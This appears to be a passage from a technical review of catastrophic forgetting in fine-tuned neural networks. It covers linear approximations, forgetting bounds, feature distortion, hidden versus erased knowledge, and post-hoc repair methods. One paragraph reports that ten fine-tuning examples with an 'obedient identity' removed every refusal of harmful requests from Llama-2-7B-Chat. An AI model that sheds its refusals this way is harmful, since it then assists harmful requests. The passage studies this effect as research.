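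Marek and colleagues found that small or heavily trained models failed to learn enough Spanish under a strong replay penalty. The capacity explanation fits this result better than sharpness does, because if sharpness had been the only obstacle, the penalty should have steered the weights along flat directions. OLMo's 7-billion-weight models showed no overtraining, which also fits the capacity explanation because they had far fewer tokens per weight, but this doesn't exclude sharpness.

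SmolLM3's forgetting jumps suddenly as sharpness rises, but sharpness may not be the cause. Lowering the learning rate also reduces the pre-training loss, so the model may be fitting more of its data at the same time.

The experiments' results may differ because they cover different ranges of tokens per weight. Watts and colleagues' 60-million-weight model had seen 3,200 tokens per weight, and with SAM it still learned code with little forgetting. It must therefore have had room for the new task, so sharpness probably made its AdamW counterpart fragile. Marek and colleagues' fullest model had seen about 17,000 tokens per weight and could well have run out of room, whatever its curvature. Lack of room and sharpness may also be linked, since a network that packs more information into each weight may need that weight to be more exact, which would make the network sharper.

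### When longer pre-training still pays

Suppose extra pre-training lowers the upstream loss by G and raises the curvature along the fine-tuning update from κ to κ′. If the update itself stays the same, the fine-tuned model still benefits upstream when

G > ½ × ‖Δ‖² × (κ′ − κ)

For example, suppose G is 0.02 and the curvature rises from 10 to 20. With a squared distance of 0.01, the extra forgetting is 0.05, which exceeds G, so the longer pre-training does harm. Halving the length of the update reduces the extra forgetting to 0.0125, which is less than G, so the longer pre-training helps. Overtraining should therefore not hurt if fine-tuning needs only a small update, or if pre-training keeps the curvature low in the directions that fine-tuning uses.

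Introducing the fine-tuning loss gradually can also help. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tests this in the setting of Springer and colleagues, moving step by step from the pre-training loss to the instruction-tuning loss. With the learning rate chosen for the downstream task, both this method and ordinary replay reduced the damage from overtraining and kept downstream performance strong.

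Longer pre-training does not make every kind of network more fragile. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) tests how much a small disturbance during fine-tuning changes the final model. Longer pre-training made the outcome more stable in small vision models. It did not consistently improve stability in BERT models saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps, and it sometimes reduced stability in models that generate text.

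## How far the account holds for neural networks

A neural network's output is not a weighted sum of its inputs, so results about linear regression carry over to it only under further assumptions:

- Fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the outputs change almost in proportion to the movement.
- The features that the network computes in its inner layers stay nearly the same.
- Errors behave like squared errors, so bias and variance add up to the total.
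- Noise in the fine-tuning data causes much of the damage.

### The straight-line approximation

If the weights θ stay close to their pre-trained values θ₀, the output for an input x is approximately

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + g(x)ᵀ(θ − θ₀)

where g(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at θ₀. The right-hand side is a linear regression whose inputs are the entries of g(x). H₁ becomes the average of g(x)g(x)ᵀ over upstream inputs, and the earlier formulas for penalties, averaging and early stopping then apply. Hao and colleagues rely on this step to connect their theorem to language models.

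The approximation gets worse quickly as the weights move. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and both weights start at 1. Raising both by 0.01 multiplies the output by 1.0201, and the approximation gives 1.02. Raising both by 0.5 multiplies the output by 2.25, but the approximation gives 2, which leaves out a fifth of the increase.

*Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) supports the approximation with a measurement on an 8-billion-weight Llama model. It compares a matrix of similarities between held-out examples before and after fine-tuning on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The alignment between the two matrices was above 0.95 at every depth and token position tested, with a median of 0.98. If alignment is the usual cosine, then at 0.98 the part of the new matrix that the old one does not account for still has about 20% of the new matrix's length. The result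 also covers only BoolQ, whereas forgetting depends on the gradients for upstream text.

A penalty that anchors the weights to their pre-trained values should make the linear approximation more accurate, because the weights move less. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, tested this on RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million weights, using LoRA. On a sentiment task, their strongest penalty reduced the distance moved from 2.52 to 0.29. The gap between the outputs of the fine-tuned and linear models fell only from 2.79 to 1.71, and accuracy fell from 91.6% to 89.3%. A very weak penalty also shortened the distance, but it widened the gap to 3.40. The linear model's weights follow their own path, so the gap reflects more than the distance moved. For squared error, their theorem gives an upper limit on the gap, but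 this limit grows with training time and does not shrink to zero however strong the penalty is.

### Accurate for small changes, wrong about forgetting

Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested the approximation directly on forgetting. They taught 320 invented associations to models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, then fine-tuned the models on 128 new associations with LoRA and plain stochastic gradient descent, tracking 64 of the old ones. An association's margin is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the most probable alternative, and the model has forgotten the association if the margin falls below zero.

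To build a linear model of a run, Su and Zhang nudged the weights in eight directions at various steps, replayed the same training batches and recorded how the margins changed. For new combinations of nudges, the linear model's predicted effects had correlations of 0.974 to 0.998 with the actual effects across six models.

But five predictions about forgetting derived from the account failed on new data. For example, one statistic was meant to rank facts by how badly the linear model would predict them. Its rank correlation with the actual errors was 0.64 at first and 0.08 on a new set of facts.

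The reason is probably that fine-tuning moves the weights much further than the tested nudges did. On the smallest model, the largest nudge tested had a length of 0.08, and the relative error there was already 37%. A typical old fact had a margin of 0.71, which fell by about 0.50 per unit of movement, so forgetting it would take a movement of about 1.4, or 18 times the tested range. This estimate assumes a linear response over the whole distance, so the true figure could be quite different. Random differences between batches alone moved the weights by about 0.77 in a 40-step run, so every run left the tested range whether or not the model forgot anything.

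A linear model that cannot predict forgetting may still limit its probability. For each fact, Su and Zhang derived the bound

probability of forgetting ≤ exp(−(a − R)² / (2(V + c(a − R)/3)))

Here a is the lowest margin during one reference run, minus a safety distance of 0.01. V is the estimated variance that random batches add to the margin, doubled for safety, and c is the largest change one step can make. R measures how much the effect of a nudge changes during the run. The bound applies only if R is smaller than a. With a = 1, V = 0.05 and c = 0.1, the bound is 0.2% if R is zero and 15% if R is 0.5.

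Su and Zhang certified a fact as safe if its bound was below 5%. They then repeated the fine-tuning up to 32 times, with the batches in different orders, for each of 112 combinations of model, data, learning rate and seed. A bound failed if the model forgot a certified fact significantly more often than the bound allowed. The simplified bound sets R to zero, and the worst-case bound also replaces V with its largest possible value.

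| Bound | Share of facts certified | Combinations with a failure | Certified facts forgotten, over all repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified | 81.0% | 14 | 344 of 118,928 |
| Complete | 23.8% | 0 | 0 of 34,256 |
| Worst-case | 17.3% | 0 | 0 of 24,688 |

The simplified bound failed on 34 facts, all with R ≥ a. The standard deviation of their margins between runs was a median of 14.6 times the predicted value, which makes the variance more than 200 times the prediction. For the 1,436 facts with R < a, the median ratio of observed to predicted standard deviation was 1.6, and the models forgot none of them in any run.

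Su and Zhang noticed this pattern after seeing part of the data, then tested it on 43 new combinations. The complete bound held in all of them. The simplified bound failed on only three facts in these combinations, too few to confirm where failures occur. Most facts with R above a also survived, so the complete bound doesn't certify many facts that are safe.

These results required plain gradient descent. Under Adam, the response to a nudge stopped scaling with the nudge's size after about ten steps. Most of the language-model experiments in earlier sections used Adam or a version of it, so the linear account is less well supported for them. The account is also more reliable for predicting small changes in average loss than for predicting whether a model will lose a particular fact. Similarly, Springer et al. and Watts et al. found their curvature formula accurate only for small updates.

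### Features that change during fine-tuning

A network can also fit the new data by changing its inner features, which linear regression treats as fixed. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) shows how this can go wrong in a two-layer linear network. The first layer computes pre-trained features, and the second, called the head, turns them into an answer. The head is new, so its weights have to start at zero or random values.

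Suppose an input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The pre-trained feature is x₁ + x₂, and the right answer is 2(x₁ + x₂). x₂ is zero in every fine-tuning example. Linear probing, which trains only the head, multiplies the feature by 2 and gives the right answer for every input.

Full fine-tuning changes both layers at once, but it can change only the feature's coefficient on x₁, because x₂ is always zero in the data. If the head starts at zero and the steps are small, training ends with the feature 1.60x₁ + x₂ and a head of 1.25. Their product is right for x₁ but gives 1.25x₂ instead of 2x₂. Stopping early does not help, because the head rises steadily from 0 to 1.25 and never reaches 2.

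The straight-line approximation captures none of this distortion. When the head is zero, a small change to the feature does not change the output, so the approximation treats the feature as frozen and predicts the linear-probing solution.

On ten image datasets, full fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy on familiar data, compared with 83% for linear probing. On shifted data, such as sketches of the same objects, it averaged 59%, compared with 66% for linear probing. These tests measure robustness on the new task, not forgetting, but the same distortion can also damage the old task. In the example, an upstream head of 1 would now give 1.60x₁ + x₂ instead of x₁ + x₂.

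As a remedy, Kumar and colleagues train the head first and then the whole network. In the example, this leaves nothing for the second stage to change. On their datasets, the two-stage method beat full fine-tuning by 1 point on familiar data and 10 on shifted data. Full fine-tuning did better than probing on shifted data when the pre-trained features were poorer or the shift was small.

Later work suggests that training the head first is not a complete remedy. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, studied a small non-linear network that already has all but one of the features it needs. Until the network learns that feature, the best head uses the old features to make up for the missing one. The head must then change again as the new feature develops, and the old features change with it. In a simulation with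 20 old features, training the head first only delayed the distortion, which ended up about as large as in full fine-tuning.

Training the inner layer much more slowly than the head also kept distortion low in the simulation, as did an anchored penalty on the inner weights. Applying the penalty to all the weights made performance much worse. The anchored penalty is therefore useful even without noisy labels, because it can stop a network from changing features that were already right. Boursier and Flammarion also prove that, with slow inner training, a network can learn the missing feature from a number of examples that does not depend on how many features it already has. The theorem assumes idealised inputs and old features that are exactly right.

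Distortion seems to depend heavily on the pre-trained model. *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026) compares full fine-tuning with a frozen network on recordings of brain activity. Full fine-tuning did worse in 28 of 109 comparisons. EEGPT lost accuracy in 19 of its 24 comparisons, while CBraMod gained in 19 of 25. The paper attributes the losses to feature distortion but does not test that explanation by training the head first.

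Language models usually keep their pre-trained output layer during fine-tuning, so they avoid the problem of a new head, but their internal computations can still change considerably. In the circuit study by Rojas Nunez and colleagues, only about half of the base model's circuit remained after supervised fine-tuning.

### Accuracy does not split into two parts

Benchmark accuracy, unlike squared error, is not the sum of a bias part and a variance part. Suppose a model answers every upstream question correctly with a margin of 3. If fine-tuning lowers every margin by 2, the model still answers everything correctly. If it instead adds random errors with a standard deviation of 1 to the margins, the model gets 0.13% of the questions wrong. With both changes together, it gets 16% wrong. Neither change does much damage alone, so the 16% cannot be meaningfully divided between them.

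Noise can improve accuracy. If fine-tuning lowers every margin by 4, the model gets every answer wrong, but adding the same random errors makes 16% of them right.

The pre-training loss does split exactly into the loss of a combined model and a variance part. One can combine the models from several fine-tuning runs by averaging the log-probabilities they give to each possible next token, then rescaling the resulting probabilities to add up to 1. The separate models' average loss is always at least as high as the combined model's, and the difference is the variance part. For example, suppose there are two possible tokens and two runs give the correct one probabilities of 80% and 20%. Their average loss is 0.916. The combined model gives the correct token 50%, a loss of 0.693, so the variance part is 0.223. The upstream bias is the combined model's loss minus the loss before fine-tuning.

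### Lost access or lost knowledge

In a rival account of forgetting, the knowledge often survives fine-tuning but the model no longer uses it. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024), Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan propose that a model implicitly infers which task a prompt calls for, and that fine-tuning shifts this inference toward the new task. The model could then retain both skills but apply the wrong one. Palit and colleagues cite Kotha and colleagues' finding that a different prompt can restore lost abilities.

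Similar evidence exists for image networks. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) describes networks trained on one group of image classes and then another. After forgetting, a linear classifier trained on the network's internal activations came within about 1% of the old accuracy for two common types of network. A control with random features did much worse, so the classifier was using information that had survived. The linear classifier relied more on earlier layers than one trained before forgetting. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) calls damage to the outputs shallow forgetting and damage to the features deep forgetting, and reports that the amount of stored old data affects the two quite differently.

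In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng and colleagues restored old-task accuracy to 96% by briefly retraining on old data after training on the new task had ended. In a sequence of tasks, freezing the bottom layers during the new task raised old-task accuracy from 11% to 44%, twice the accuracy of the best other method they tried.

They also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that made it adopt an obedient identity. The model had refused every harmful request in a standard test before this fine-tuning, and it refused none afterwards. Training it on ten refusals brought its refusal rate back to about 99%. This recovery is weaker evidence that the original safety training survived, because a model that refused every request, harmful or not, would score 100% on that test.

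### A shift that hides old facts

Palit and colleagues explain how fine-tuning can hide facts without erasing them. They trained a small language model on two sets of invented biographies, A and B. The answers to questions about people in A came from one half of the possible answers, and those for B from the other half. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from B's half.

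Early in fine-tuning, every example pushes the model toward B's half of the answers. The questions are all worded similarly, so their internal representations share a common part, and the push also moves the representations of old facts. The model then stops giving the right answers for A, although the right answer usually still ranks first within A's half. In a simplified model, this common shift grows at a rate proportional to α, the share of structure the questions have in common.

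The recovery depends on normalisation, a standard operation that rescales each internal representation to a fixed length. The more of this length the common shift takes up, the less is left for the information that distinguishes one fact from another. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, it relies on that information, so further training shrinks the shift and the model recovers the facts in A. Without normalisation, the simplified model never recovered them.

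Palit and colleagues checked this by subtracting the average change in output scores from each old fact's scores. The collapse disappeared, leaving only a slow decline. When they drew the new answers from both halves, there was steady forgetting but no collapse, even without the subtraction.

OLMo 2 1B showed a similar pattern when tested on real facts it could recall before fine-tuning. After training on invented people, recall of the old facts collapsed and then recovered. After training on real products and their manufacturers, recall never recovered. The proposed explanation is that the type of product partly predicts the manufacturer, so the common shift remains useful and training never removes it.

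In both cases, deleting the strongest direction from every weight update restored recall of most of the old facts, while deleting a random direction of the same size had no effect. Deleting the strongest direction also reduced recall of the new facts somewhat. Even so, once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited model had at the same level of new learning.

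### Repairing a model after fine-tuning

*Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) repairs a fine-tuned model using only its weights and those of the original. The method splits the update to each weight matrix into independent directions, keeps the strongest and deletes the rest. For a square matrix, it keeps directions whose strength is more than 2.86 times the median. The idea is that the new task needs only a few strong directions, while the many weak ones are mostly random noise from training.

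A Qwen model with 4 billion weights and a Llama model with 3 billion were fine-tuned separately on each of seven tasks, then tested on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 results, 30 fell by at least 3 points and 55 rose by at least 3 points. The table compares the repair with averaging the fine-tuned and original weights.

| Result | Spectral repair | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the losses recovered | 80.9% | 76.3% |
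| Share of the gains on other benchmarks kept | 73.1% | 55.8% |
| Share of the new task's accuracy kept | 97.3% | 97.5% |

The spectral repair and averaging recover about the same share of the losses, given standard errors of 4 to 5 points, but the spectral repair keeps more of the gains. In the most extreme case, training Qwen on medical questions reduced its accuracy on school maths problems from 93.0% to 1.1%. The spectral repair recovered 88% of that loss and averaging recovered 92%.

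Abro and Tahir restore old abilities by deleting an update's weak directions, whereas Palit and colleagues do so by deleting the strongest ones. The experiments use different models, tasks and tests, so the results don't conflict, but they show that harmful changes can occur in both weak and strong directions. A direction's strength therefore isn't a reliable sign of whether it is noise. A systematic change spread thinly over many directions would look like noise in a single update. Comparing two independent runs would distinguish such a change from noise, because only the systematic change would recur.

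*HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged and adds a small correction network with about 10 million weights. A gate switches the correction on for general prompts and off for prompts from the new domain. A second network generates the correction from the differences between the fine-tuned and original models' internal activations. On three domains absent from this second network's training data, the repaired models reached 93.4% of the original general score and kept 99.5% of the fine-tuned score on the new domain.

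This is a useful repair but weak evidence that the knowledge had survived. Tang and colleagues trained their correction networks on labelled examples of general tasks, so the corrections could come from learning those tasks again.

### Does recovery contradict the bias-variance account?

The bias-variance account mostly does not hold for neural networks. Bias and variance describe whether an error would recur in another fine-tuning run on fresh data, whereas retraining on old examples shows whether many old facts share the same error.

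Suppose fine-tuning shifts the outputs for all old facts by 3 and adds a separate error with variance 0.5 to each. The mean squared error is 9.5. Ten old examples are enough to estimate the common shift with a variance of 0.05, and correcting for it reduces the error to 0.55. The correction works equally well whether the shift would recur in every run or is specific to this one.

In Palit and colleagues' experiments, the common shift is upstream bias, because it would recur in any run whose answers came from the same half, but it is easy to undo. Part of the slow, lasting erosion depends on which new facts are used, because each old fact drifts toward the answers of the new facts that most resemble it. That part counts as variance if the new facts are a sample from a larger subject, and as bias if the developer wants the model to learn those particular facts.

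The collapse and recovery contradict the simplest linear theory. If the pre-trained weights are exactly right and the same axes fit both tasks, gradient descent moves the weights steadily away from their pre-trained values along every axis, so upstream error can only rise. If the axes differ, upstream error can fall again even in linear regression, because movement in one direction can cancel the effect of movement in another. But in Palit and colleagues' simplified model, the recovery needed normalisation, which linear regression lacks.

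### Separating bias from variance in real models

Two kinds of randomness affect a fine-tuned model. Data noise comes from which examples and labels the developer happened to collect. Order noise comes from the order of the batches and the random starting values of any new weights. Repeating a run on the same data with another random seed changes only the order noise, while repeating it on fresh data changes both.

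Averaging the outputs of several runs separates order noise, data noise and bias. Suppose one run has an average upstream squared error of 1.5 above the starting level. Averaging four seeds on the same data lowers this to 1.35, and averaging four runs, each on fresh data, lowers it to 1.125. An average of four runs removes three quarters of the randomness that differs between them. The first drop is 0.15, so order noise contributes 0.15 × 4/3 = 0.2. The second is 0.375, so both kinds of noise together contribute 0.375 × 4/3 = 0.5. That leaves 0.3 for data noise and 1 for bias. For pre-training loss, the method averages log-probabilities instead of outputs, and the 4/3 correction is only approximate. Averaging the weights would give the same answer only if the network were linear.

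Changing the data gives two further tests:

- Training on more distinct examples for the same number of steps should reduce the variance but leave the bias about the same.
- Adding label noise of known size should increase forgetting in a straight line. If doubling the noise variance raises forgetting from 1.5 to 2, the original noise contributed 0.5.

The second test works for numerical labels. With text, replacing correct answers with random wrong ones also changes what the model learns on average, so it adds bias as well as variance.

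No published study seems to have fine-tuned a language model on several fresh samples of data and divided the forgetting in this way. Existing repeated runs mostly measure variation due to the order of the training data. Hao and colleagues trained with five seeds on the same Dolly examples, and Su and Zhang changed only the order of the batches between runs. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites earlier work on BERT in which both the starting weights and the order of the data contributed to differences in downstream results.

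*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) also used three seeds on the same instruction data. Scores for cognitive biases (human-like errors of judgement, unrelated to statistical bias) varied moderately between seeds, and some were near zero with one seed but much higher with another. Scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, varied somewhat less, so a developer who measured variance only on such a test could underestimate how much other behaviour depends on chance.

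The optimiser also affects how much a model forgets. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) compares fine-tuning with AdamW to fine-tuning with methods based on Muon, an optimiser that makes each update about equally large in all its independent directions. At the same fine-tuning loss, the Muon-based methods caused about 1.6 times as much forgetting as AdamW in one small model and 2.1 times as much in another. The tasks and labels were the same, so neither the task difference nor label noise alone explains how much a model forgets. The study's error bars come from three pre-training seeds, which are a separate source of variation.

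Experiments that vary the amount of fine-tuning data suggest that forgetting comes mostly from bias. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, every model forgot more after fine-tuning on about 54 million sentences than after about 100,000, and some translation models lost almost all ability to translate language pairs missing from the new data. If label noise had caused most of the damage, more data should have reduced it. But more sentences usually also mean more training steps, which move the weights further from their starting point. Bethune and colleagues' runs have a similar problem, because larger datasets allowed longer training. Neither comparison shows how much noise contributes when the number of steps stays the same.

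Han and colleagues came closer to a direct test by tracking individual output weights during training on Korean text. The weights drifted steadily, which also points to bias.
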